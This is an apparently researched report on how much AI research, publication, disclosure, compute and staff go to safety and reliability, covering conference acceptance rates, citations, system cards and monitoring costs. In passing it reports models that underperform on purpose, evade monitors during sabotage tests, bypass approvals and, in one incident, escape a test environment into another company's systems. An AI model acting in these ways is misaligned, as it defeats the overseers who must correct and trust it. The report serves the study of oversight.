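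In 2026, the acceptance rates of two topics typically differed by about six percentage points among papers scoring about 5.0. The five most successful topics at that score had an average acceptance rate of 52.6% and the five least successful 6.6%, but Xu and colleagues point out that picking out the extremes exaggerates the effect of topic.

*Decoupling Scores and Text* (2026) reports that simple models can predict about 91% of ICLR decisions from the ratings alone, which leaves little for topic to explain once the ratings are known. But reviewers' topic preferences could affect the ratings themselves, which this test would not detect. Xu and colleagues found that papers on the 20 topics with the lowest acceptance rates also received ratings about 0.6 points lower on average, though those papers may have been weaker.

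Xu and colleagues give yearly figures for two fast-growing topics close to reliability and oversight: hallucination mitigation and "LLM-as-judge", the use of large language models (LLMs) to grade the work of other models. LLM-as-judge serves both oversight and ordinary benchmarking.

| Topic | Submissions, 2025 and 2026 | Accepted in 2025 | Accepted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination mitigation | 39 and 108 | 41.0% | 28.7% |
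| LLM-as-judge | 72 and 230 | 41.7% | 29.1% |
| Test-time scaling (more computation per answer) | 34 and 323 | 55.9% | 37.5% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 85 and 327 | 38.8% | 31.2% |
| LLM agents | 107 and 318 | 29.9% | 26.1% |
| Graph neural networks | 416 and 444 | 28.6% | 19.8% |
| Average for the whole conference | | 32.2% | 28.5% |

Both topics had acceptance rates well above the conference average in 2025 and level with it in 2026. They lagged behind some capability topics, such as test-time scaling, but did better than work on LLM agents. The samples are small. Hallucination mitigation's 28.7% is 31 papers out of 108, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 38%. Still, there is no sign in these figures of a penalty for reliability work. Newness seems to matter more than whether a topic concerns reliability. The ten emerging topics that Xu and colleagues selected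 averaged 32.5% in 2026, against 24.6% for ten established topics with little or no growth, most of them conventional capability subjects.

The acceptance rate for datasets and benchmarks, a category that covers tests of every kind, also held up. It fell by only 3.6 percentage points between 2024 and 2026, while submissions rose 459%. The rate for the whole conference fell by 3.7 points in 2026 alone. Reviewers evidently didn't turn against benchmarks as more were submitted.

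In one contrary result, ICLR's "Societal/Fairness" category was among the three with the largest disadvantage, but ICLR used all three labels only in 2024, and Xu and colleagues suspect that unclear definitions explain part of the result. The 2026 figures also need some caution because the organizers reset scores and assigned new area chairs after someone leaked the identities of authors and reviewers midway through the process. ICLR (2026) reported that acceptance still followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years.

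Even a clear difference in acceptance rates between topics would not prove that reviewers were unfair, because papers with the same score may differ in quality and research communities may differ in experience. In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) found that clearer writing, earlier submission, and prompt, substantial replies to reviewers were all associated with higher acceptance at ICLR. A topic that attracts many newcomers could have a lower acceptance rate for those reasons alone.

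*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) tests for a higher standard applied to certain authors, rather than to certain topics. Among borderline ICLR papers with equal scores, those without an author from a top-25 institution had an acceptance rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower. If area chairs were holding these authors to a higher standard, only their better papers would be accepted, and some good ones would be rejected. Both their accepted and their rejected papers should then do better afterward than other authors' papers with the same scores. In 27 tests of this kind, covering prestige, country and gender, Ibrahim and colleagues found no reliable pattern that matched a higher standard, though they stress that this doesn't prove equal treatment.

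A similar test could show whether good monitoring papers are losing out to weaker capability papers. It would be harder to run, because citations are one of the main measures of later success and some topics attract more of them regardless of quality.

The conference's highest honors are weaker evidence, but they don't suggest disdain for reliability either. ICLR's fact sheet for 2026 lists two outstanding papers. One, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, used more than 200,000 simulated conversations to show that leading models performed on average 39% worse when users revealed what they wanted over several turns than when they gave full instructions at once. It attributes most of the drop to unreliability and only a little to lost ability. The other, a mathematical paper on how compactly transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) can represent concepts,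 proved that verifying even simple properties of transformers is intractable in general. Neither paper gives operators a tool, but both are about the limits of dependability and checking.

### Safety papers get more citations

ETO found that for 2018–2023, the average safety article had 28 citations and the average AI article had 16. If the field looked down on safety work, one would expect safety articles to be cited less.

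ETO's newer tables, for 2019–2024, break the averages down by authors' country and employer:

| Authors from | Citations per safety article | Citations per AI article |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 48.1 | 33.9 |
| China | 35.5 | 22.3 |
| United Kingdom | 37.8 | 34.2 |
| Germany | 32.3 | 27.1 |
| India | 13.0 | 11.4 |
| Amazon | 59.0 | 44.7 |
| Microsoft | 99.7 | 104.7 |
| Meta | 70.5 | 112.2 |
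| Nvidia | 61.2 | 102.7 |

Safety articles average more citations than AI articles as a whole in all nine countries that appear in both of ETO's tables, one for safety and one for all of AI. The advantage within a country is usually smaller than the overall advantage of 28 to 16, probably in part because American authors write a larger share of safety articles than of AI articles, and their papers attract many citations in any field.

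Safety research's citation advantage is less consistent among companies. At five of the nine companies that appear in both tables, safety articles have fewer citations than the company's AI articles in general, and at Meta and Nvidia they have far fewer. A researcher at one of those companies would not obviously get more citations by moving to safety.

A few famous papers don't account for the whole difference in average citations. ETO also reports citations for the top tenth of articles in each field. Without these, the remaining American articles average about 18 citations for safety and 11 for AI. This comparison is rough, because a slightly larger share of American AI articles than of American safety articles is in the top tenth. Safety articles also tend to be newer, since the field has grown faster, so they have had less time to collect citations.

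The citation figures suggest that researchers don't ignore safety work once it is published, but it is still a small share of AI research. ETO's *The state of global AI research* put safety at 2% of AI articles for 2017–2022, even though safety research had grown 315% over the period, compared with 121% for AI research as a whole. The 2019–2024 tables imply about 3%, based on totals of roughly 56,000 safety articles and 1.9 million AI articles, which are inferred from the shares with American authors. Part of that increase may come from better records, because ETO has improved its underlying data. For comparison, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts medicine at about 10% of AI articles.

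Safety had 2% of the articles but about 3.5% of the citations to AI research, because its articles averaged 28 citations against 16. Readers may want more safety research than researchers supply. If so, the citations support the claim that safety is undersupplied but count against the claim that readers neglect it. They would also help explain why researchers have been moving into the field.

But an average doesn't show how many citations one more paper would get. The well-cited articles may be on popular subjects such as interpretability, and another paper on audit logs might get very few. ETO's definition is also too broad to show how often papers on reliability and oversight in particular are cited. And citations mostly record use by other researchers. An engineer who installs a monitor on a company's payment system has no reason to cite the paper that described it.

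Authors' employers affect citations too. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares generative AI papers from five leading companies and six American universities. Company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22, with each institution credited according to its share of the authors. Company papers were also more likely to be among the most cited 1%, even after controlling for subject. High citation counts for safety papers may therefore partly reflect the fame and resources of the companies that publish them.

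### What papers value and which problems they study

For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues annotated 100 highly cited ICML and NeurIPS papers from 2008–2009 and 2018–2019 line by line to see what researchers present as the merits of their work. Of the 59 values they identified, the papers most often appealed to performance, generalization, quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work and novelty. Only 15% of the papers connected their project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible negative effects.

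The list includes some of what makes a system reliable. Generalization, for instance, means that a method works on data it has not seen before. But a regression test or an audit log is rarely novel and may not raise performance, so researchers would have had trouble making the usual case for one. The study describes the field before the surge in safety papers, and researchers may well argue for their work differently now.

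Strauss and colleagues cover a more recent period, January 2020 to March 2025. They used a language model to identify 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 on generative AI. These subjects made up 16% of companies' papers and 12% of universities'. This is evidence against the view that commercial pressure drives companies out of safety research altogether.

Strauss and colleagues criticize the companies' choice of problems. Company research on safety and reliability concentrated on training models to behave as intended and testing them, mostly before release. The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for high-stakes subjects that arise once people use a system: medicine, finance, commercial uses such as hiring, misinformation, persuasion and other effects on behavior, disclosure and auditing, copyright, and factual or coding errors. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university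 papers matched. They found just four papers in the whole collection on the practice of moderating and filtering what models produce.

These low figures partly reflect the search terms. The medical search used terms such as "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so it could miss a paper on diagnosis that contained none of these. It matched about 1.5% of the university papers, far below ETO's 10% for medicine in AI research generally, although ETO's figure includes much that has nothing to do with generative AI. The 4% and 6% are also too high in one respect, because they include any generative AI paper that matched, whether or not it concerned safety. Based on the percentages that Strauss and colleagues give for each subject, only about two fifths of the matching papers concerned safety.

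Companies and universities also differ in the subjects they study. Companies published 9 medical papers and 8 on misinformation, while universities published 53 on each. On hallucinations and factual or coding errors, companies published 24 papers and universities 28. As a share of total output, the companies' figure is about twice the universities'. Wrong answers and broken code drive customers away, so companies have a commercial reason to study them. They have less reason to publish research on harms that fall mainly on other people. The pattern is consistent with these incentives, but there are too few papers to establish that they explain it, and universities may do more medical work simply because many of them have hospitals.

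All of these counts omit unpublished work, so they can't show how much reliability testing companies do. ETO cautions that companies may never publish their research, or even write it up. Strauss and colleagues found that published generative AI papers declined between 2023 and 2024, particularly steeply at Google DeepMind, and suggest that the company may be withholding work for competitive reasons. Reliability work may be especially likely to stay internal, since a company's best evidence about failures comes from its own customers' data.

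## What AI companies announce and what they leave out

When OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a model, it normally publishes a launch post for customers and the press, and a system card, which is a longer document on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The company chooses what goes into both, so the documents show which results it wants buyers to see.

### Which test results companies publish

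*Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, compares seven leading models released in 2025. One table shows which of nine capability benchmarks each developer reported. These include exam questions, competition mathematics, coding and visual puzzles. A second table covers nine "responsible AI" benchmarks, on topics such as social bias, factual accuracy, manipulation of users and resistance to jailbreaks.

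| Model | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 36 of 63 | 5 of 63 |

Developers reported 57% of the possible results on capability tests and 8% of those on other tests. GPT-5.2's only non-capability result is for StrongREJECT, a jailbreak test that none of the other six developers reported, so buyers had no results to compare it with.

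The choice of benchmarks exaggerates the difference somewhat. Stanford HAI describes the capability benchmarks as the shared standard for reporting, so developers were bound to report results for many of them. It dates seven of the nine responsible-AI benchmarks to between 2021 and 2024, and developers may drop an old test once their models pass it easily. Neither list includes a benchmark devoted to consistency across repeated runs, so the comparison provides little information about that part of reliability.

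A developer may also have run tests even where its cell is empty. Gemini 3 has no entries in the second table, yet Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* assesses whether the model could help people cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gives results on conversations that earlier models had handled badly. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the leading companies run internal evaluations and attack their own models to find weaknesses, but criticizes them for rarely publishing the results in a form that outsiders can compare.

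Public information is scarcer for agents. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by the end of 2025. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, eight of them on safety, evaluation and social impact, and gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. Developers had published capability benchmark results for nine.

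Five agents had safety results and nine had capability results. The gap is smaller than for the leading models, mainly because most agent developers publish few test results of any kind. The imbalance is clearer across the whole index. The eight safety items make up 18% of the entries but nearly 60% of the blanks, because developers describe their products' features at length and say much less about safeguards. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself, according to AI Agent Index's *Further Details*.

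Staufer and colleagues wrote "none found" where they could find no public information, and "none" only where they could confirm that something did not exist. They found no public information about testing for the 25 agents, but some of the developers may have tested thoroughly in private. The team also did not count evidence about the underlying model. Most of the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which have their own system cards, but an agent's risks also depend on its tools, memory and permissions. For example, PocketOS could not have learned from any test of Claude Opus 4.6 alone that its access token reached the production database.

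A broader measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 points, from training data to economic impact. The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. It rose in 2024 partly because researchers asked developers for information. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), they contacted 19 developers, and the 14 that agreed to take part sent in reports on each indicator. The researchers revised the indicators in 2025, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out, so the 2024 and 2025 averages aren't directly comparable. But the new criteria probably don't explain all of Meta's drop from 60 to 31, because it is so large.

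*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies tend to disclose evaluations of both capabilities and risks. They are much less open about their methods, the role of third parties, and whether anyone else could reproduce the results. An outsider would need these details to check a company's claims.

### Safety's share of company research posts

Companies also announce research between releases. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collects 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications page since 2023. A language model used each title to estimate the probability that the subject was safety, capabilities or something else. The analysis counted a post or paper as safety research if the probability of safety rounded up to one, then fitted a trend for each company.

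The share of publications about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic, the company best known for safety. According to the analysis, Anthropic may be doing as much safety research as before while its product teams publish more. Anthropic also puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment site, which the count did not cover.

These trends don't support strong conclusions. OpenAI published about six posts a year, so one post changes a year's share by about 17 percentage points. The count gives equal weight to a paper in DeepMind's index and a post on OpenAI's front page, though a company puts far more effort into promoting the post. DeepMind also publishes a lot of natural science, which lowers safety's share regardless of how the company divides its work on general-purpose models.

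The count probably also misses more capability work than safety work, because companies lose more by publishing the techniques behind their best models than by publishing safety research. Safety's share of the published posts is therefore probably higher than its share of the work. Outsiders would need internal records to measure the difference.

### GPT-6 Astra's launch post and system card

The best evidence that companies take safety reporting seriously is the length of their system cards. Few industries publish as much about a new product's defects on the day it goes on sale. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has 244 pages, according to *Overview*, a wiki devoted to it. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published about two months later, has 319 pages, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

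OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its system card, including appendices added later, is roughly nine times as long as the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. The post ends with 40 rows of benchmark results, 34 on capability and six on alignment.

The alignment rows also give a buyer less to compare. OpenAI gives a score for at least one Anthropic or Google model in 26 of the 34 capability rows, but in only one of the six alignment rows. That row comes from OpenAI's own test of safe computer use, on which Astra scored 2.4% and the three Claude models scored between 9.5% and 18.3% (lower is better). The other five alignment rows compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, or give no comparison.

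OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers much more, including several subjects absent from the main text of the launch post:

| Subject | Launch post | System card |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within authorized limits | Astra exceeded them in 0% of cases on one test, Sol in 48% | Adds that Astra drew about half as many serious flags as Sol in a simulation with 54,000 coding tasks |
| Weaknesses of the alignment tests | Not discussed | The model may recognize a test, and passing doesn't establish reliability elsewhere |
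| Monitoring the model's reasoning | Harder than with Sol; no figures | Adds that Astra can underperform on purpose without detection and can sometimes evade monitors during sabotage tasks |
| Jailbreaks | Resistance is stronger; no figures | Refusal rates with margins of error, and results under repeated attack |
| Prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads) | Not discussed | Resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79% |
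| Hacking ability | Five benchmark rows; meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold | Same threshold; adds the controls on OpenAI's own use of the model |
| Users under 18 | Not discussed | Results in six categories |

The first row shows how the choice of figure can affect a reader's impression. The launch post includes the improvement from 48% to zero on a test that tempted models to break out of a hard or impossible task, which makes the problem look solved. It leaves out the less dramatic result from the simulation, which used tasks from OpenAI's own coding work that are closer to what customers do. That result was also good news for OpenAI, with an improvement of about half.

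Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of its alignment tests, explaining how they related to the model's training and adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A customer who read only the launch post would have missed this caution. The card's change log also records a correction to the model's health benchmark scores, which a misconfigured test had distorted.

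The launch post left out impressive figures on prompt injection. If each attack succeeded or failed independently, a model that resists 96.23% of attacks would have about a 2% chance of resisting 100 in a row. At 99.79%, the chance is 81%. In its test of repeated jailbreak attempts, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt, which is the same logic as pass^k. So the card does include reliability in the strict sense, at least for models under attack.

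OpenAI's launch post says that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter post from the same day, lists the decline among its seven main points. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) mentions both the benchmark gains and the model's greater ability to hide its reasoning in its headline. But the launch post's results table has no row for monitorability, so readers couldn't see how far it had fallen or whether Anthropic's and Google's models were any better.

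Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 two days earlier. The benchmark table in its launch post, *Made with Fable 5.1*, contains only capability tests, and a long prose section on safety follows it. Anthropic admits that the model can still sometimes bypass approvals, and that its tests give it less visibility into very long tasks and into several agents working together. The section has no figures on alignment. Its most prominent figures are for safeguards that interrupt users less, with about 60% fewer interventions in a coding session and 85% fewer on harmless biology and medical questions. For customers, these are real improvements in reliability, and the ones they would pay for.

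Long system cards can discourage close reading. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by a writer who reviews each new card, introduces the 319 pages under the heading "Another Week Another Giant System Card" and passes quickly over whatever had not changed much since the last few. If a practiced reader skims, a manager choosing between two chatbots is unlikely to read either card in full, and one who did would still find it hard to compare the companies' results.

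### Why silence costs companies so little

Economists have a standard argument for expecting sellers to reveal the quality of their products even when no law requires it. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, each seller can prove its own quality at no cost, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth.

1. If every seller stays silent, buyers assume the average, 50. Any seller above 50 can get a better price by publishing.
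2. Buyers then realize that the silent sellers are all below 50, with an average of 25. Sellers above 25 now gain by publishing.
3. The average for silent sellers falls to 12.5, and so on, until only the very worst have nothing to gain.

Economists use the term "unraveling" for what happens when buyers assume that any result a company withholds is bad, which pushes companies to disclose. If this happened in AI, companies would lose sales by leaving out safety results.

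OpenAI's launch post shows Astra trailing at least one Claude model in five capability rows, but no model in the alignment rows. One of the five is the widely followed Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where Astra scored 61.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. Leaving out the unfavorable numbers would have gained OpenAI little, since anyone can look up that index and would notice the omission.

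Unraveling requires buyers to know that the seller has a result to reveal. When some sellers have never run the test, a seller with a poor result can hide among them. Let λ be the share of sellers that have tested, and put quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Tested sellers publish if their quality is above some cutoff x. A seller exactly at the cutoff does equally well either way, so x must equal the average quality of everyone who stays silent:

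x = [(1 − λ)/2 + λx²/2] / [(1 − λ) + λx].

The numerator adds up the quality of the untested sellers, who average one half, and of the tested sellers below the cutoff. The denominator is the share of sellers in those two groups. If every seller has tested, x is zero and unraveling is complete. If nine in ten have tested, tested sellers below 0.24 stay silent. If only half have tested, the cutoff is 0.41, so about two fifths of tested sellers can keep their results private without buyers thinking less of them than of a seller that never tested.

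The 25 agents without published safety results may include some that nobody tested, some that did badly in tests, and some that did well but whose developers saw no point in publishing the results. Buyers can't tell which are which, and neither could Staufer and colleagues.

The leading model developers can hide less, because everyone knows that they test their models, but outsiders can't always tell what a company tested or when. In 2025 OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because, it said, the model was "not a frontier model", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*. Google released its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late and would not confirm whether government bodies such as AISI had taken part in testing. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) describes the lawmakers' letter of complaint and Google's reply that it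 was keeping its public commitments. The later system cards are far more detailed, but readers still can't tell from them which tests a company ran and left out.

Buyers also need to be able to compare what companies tell them. A score of 2.4% on a private test means little unless other companies' models have taken the same test under the same conditions, and OpenAI gave rivals' scores in only one alignment row. Comparing a company's new results with its earlier ones can be just as difficult. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones because its policies, graders and data change. Public leaderboards could provide a common scale, but they mostly rank capability.

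Some properties are hard to measure on a common scale. Stanford HAI notes that a fairness measure suited to a hiring tool may not suit a clinic. That is a good reason for the blanks in a table on bias, but not for missing results on jailbreak resistance or consistency across repeated runs, which testers can measure in much the same way for any model.

Companies use a common scale when buyers have one. Of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index, 25 had documented compliance with some standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, which cover data security and which corporate purchasing departments commonly ask for. The same developers mostly left the safety results blank. Agents sold to businesses had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety items empty, against 44% for chat products. Business customers seem to get evidence on subjects that have a recognized certificate, but little on how the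 agent behaves.

Other evidence suggests that business customers can get companies to disclose more when they press for it. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes companies that sell to businesses as considerably more transparent, based on the 2025 scores. The four such companies averaged about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing the resources that go into building a model. With only four companies, one or two unusual firms could account for much of the difference, and IBM, the top scorer, may be one of them.

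Stanford HAI attributes the pattern in the 2025 scores to how much each company chooses to prioritize transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. The scores do vary widely, with companies clustered around 75, 35 and 15 points (Stanford University, 2025). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* puts more weight on incentives. It finds that the largest developers rank in the middle and suggests that they want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but gain nothing from a high one. Both explanations can hold, because companies are freer to follow their own preferences when the market doesn't reward openness much or punish its absence.

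### Lawsuits and misuse as reasons for silence

Companies may also have better reasons for not publishing safety results than wanting to hide poor ones. If a company publishes the rate at which its agent deletes files by mistake, a customer who later loses a database can cite the figure to show that the company knew of the danger. A company that advertises a safety score also risks being accused of misleading buyers if the product does worse in use.

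Legal risk plausibly explains some of the omissions. Stanford HAI finds that training data is among the areas with the most missing information, and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* notes that without it, outsiders can hardly assess which copyrighted works went into a model. Companies facing copyright claims have an obvious motive to withhold this information. Legal risk is a weaker explanation for missing safety benchmarks. OpenAI disclosed that Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, which would be more useful to a plaintiff than a middling score for social bias. Withholding results also offers only partial protection, because a court can order a company to hand them over.

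The risk of misuse is a stronger reason to withhold information, but it applies to fewer facts. During its tests, Astra found and used two previously unknown software vulnerabilities, which OpenAI is reporting privately to the software's maintainers. Publishing the details first would have helped attackers, as would publishing a working jailbreak or the exact rules of a monitor. Publishing test questions can also spoil a test, since the questions may end up in the training data of later models.

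None of this prevents a company from publishing a success rate. The Astra card gives refusal rates for jailbreaks without printing the jailbreaks. To make such rates comparable, an outside tester could keep its questions secret, run them on every company's model and publish only the scores. Gray Swan, a firm that attacks AI systems to test them, already works with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies would have to let it use the same tests on all of them and accept that some would come last. They have little reason to agree while staying silent has few consequences, which laws requiring disclosure could change.

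## Where the money, computing power and staff go

Companies rarely disclose their budgets, computing power and staff lists in enough detail to reveal unpublished work on reliability and oversight. Most public figures are outsiders' estimates, and nearly all are for the broad category of "safety".

### Spending on safety and spending on AI

*Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki page, estimates global spending on AI safety at about $700 million to $1.25 billion a year and investment in AI capabilities at more than $100 billion. It gives the ratio of capabilities to safety spending as roughly 100 or 150 to 1, but dividing $100 billion by its low and high safety estimates gives 143 and 80. According to the page, the figures depend heavily on what counts as safety spending, and another model on the same wiki starts from about $500 million a year. The page is a secondary source, so its figures support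 an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

Safety spending looks much smaller when compared with capital investment in AI. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies expect to make nearly $700 billion in AI capital investments this year. That is between $560 and $1,000 for every dollar spent on safety.

Capital spending is a poor measure of capability research because it includes data center leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems, and many of the chips are used to answer customers' questions. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Safety researchers also run their experiments in these data centers, so a little of the $700 billion goes to safety.

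Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows $8.945 billion of computing power and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company then spent nearly $10 billion on computing power in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that its commitments to buy more come to roughly $800 billion.

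None of these totals separates safety from other uses of the chips, so outsiders can learn the share used for safety only if a company discloses it.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, spread over four years, but dissolved the team in May 2024.

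The essay *AI Safety at a crossroads* describes the 20% as a promise that OpenAI could no longer keep as investment grew and competition increased. This is a commentator's judgment rather than an accounting, but it is consistent with Jan Leike's account. Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. In August, Fortune (2024) reported an exodus of OpenAI's safety researchers.

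The promise was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered a fixed amount of computing power, 20% of what OpenAI had in 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has been roughly tripling each year, according to Josh You. If its computing power grew at the same rate, the total would be 27 times as large after three years, and OpenAI could keep its promise in full by giving safety about 0.7% of it.

### Anthropic's 6%

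In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies report how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI does, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic also reported that safety work used about 6% of its own research and development compute between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research carried out by AI used about 12%.

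Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute only. To convert it into a share of all compute, or into money, one also needs to know how much compute goes to research and how much to customers:

safety compute = total compute × research's share × 6%.

The table applies this to an annual rate of $40 billion, four times Anthropic's spending in the third quarter. The research shares are assumptions.

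| Research's share of compute | Safety's share of all compute | Safety compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.5% | $0.6 billion |
| 50% | 3% | $1.2 billion |
| 75% | 4.5% | $1.8 billion |

If Anthropic divides its compute evenly between research and customers, its safety compute alone costs about as much as the upper end of the wiki's estimate for the entire world. This calculation is rough because it extrapolates from one week in July to a full year and assumes that infrastructure costs rise in proportion to use, but it suggests that the wiki's estimate is out of date or leaves out most computing power. Ratios such as 100 to 1 are therefore not very reliable, though safety's share is clearly small.

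The 6% may also understate how much safety work Anthropic does. The company said safety research usually needs much less compute than training a leading model, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, while an engineer who narrows an agent's access permissions uses almost no compute. A company could double its staff for that kind of work without noticeably changing its compute figures.

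Anthropic's figure could also be too high, because the company decided for itself what to count as safety, and the label can cover research that also makes models more useful. It chose to publish the figure while its chief executive was calling for a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic is the only leading developer in these comparisons with such a figure, and its rivals may spend more or less.

### The cost of monitoring

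Monitoring uses more compute than many other kinds of oversight, because the monitor is usually an AI model itself. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work. The system adds about 20% to the compute cost of whatever it covers, and OpenAI said it would not pass this cost on to customers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

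This 20% has nothing to do with the 20% that OpenAI promised in 2023. If the system covers a fraction m of the company's other computing, monitoring takes up

0.2m/(1 + 0.2m)

of the total. Covering everything would use about 17% of all compute, covering a quarter would use 5%, and covering a tenth would use 2%. The cost to OpenAI therefore depends mostly on how much work it considers risky enough to monitor.

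OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems and attacked them to find weaknesses. It put its largest planned training run on hold too. Both delays were partly because of a breach in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Delays like this can cost a company more than its safety staff do, but estimates of safety spending are unlikely to include them.

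Anthropic relies heavily on automated systems to monitor AI agents. One system checks agents' actions before they happen. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in every 47,000, 凤凰网 reports. A second system reviews completed work. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further checks, and about 50 of the most urgent go to a person.

So people see one in 2,000 of the transcripts that the second system marks. Whether that is enough depends on how well the software ranks them, since a serious case in the other 99,950 would never reach a human reviewer. Counting staff can therefore leave out most of a company's oversight. A hundred reviewers could not read what this system processes in a week, and Anthropic can expand the system by buying chips.

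### Comparing companies' computing power

Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that compute is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research. Chips are expensive physical objects, and the software that schedules work on them already keeps records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a standard way to turn those records into public figures:

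1. The company logs every job in a database, with its type, the user, the model, the data, the kind of chip and the number of chip-hours.
2. It weights the hours by type of chip, because an hour on a new chip does more than an hour on an old one.
3. It classifies each job as capability work or something else.
4. It publishes the totals.

Dean and Larsen think a company determined to cheat could defeat this basic version by logging a training run under another heading. They argue that further auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, auditors could still detect a large cut in capability research, but the error would be far too large for checking safety's share, which at Anthropic is about 6% of research compute and less of the total.

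Their main division is also between capability work and everything else, including serving customers. In one of their hypothetical examples, capability research falls from 66% to 20% of compute and serving customers takes 51%, which leaves 29% for safety and all other purposes combined.

Even an accurate figure for safety's share of research compute doesn't show where any extra safety compute came from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Suppose the company has 100 units: 50 for customers, 47 for capability research and three for safety, which is 6% of its research compute. It then gives safety five more units.

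| Source of the five units | Safety's share of research compute | Capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 14.5% | 47 units |
| Capability research | 16% | 42 units |

The published shares would be almost the same, but only the second company would have slowed its capability research. In Gan's model, new capabilities arrive later if the compute comes from capability research, but not if it comes from customers. The delay gives safety researchers more time and makes customers wait longer for better models. Which source harms customers less depends on how much they would gain once the company finished its research.

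### How many people work on safety

In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson tried to count safety staff directly. She wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) that the people making sure AI is safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and called the investment in them close to a rounding error. Other accounts of the column put the count at about 373 full-time staff at four companies, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI reportedly had about 200 of them and xAI two or three.

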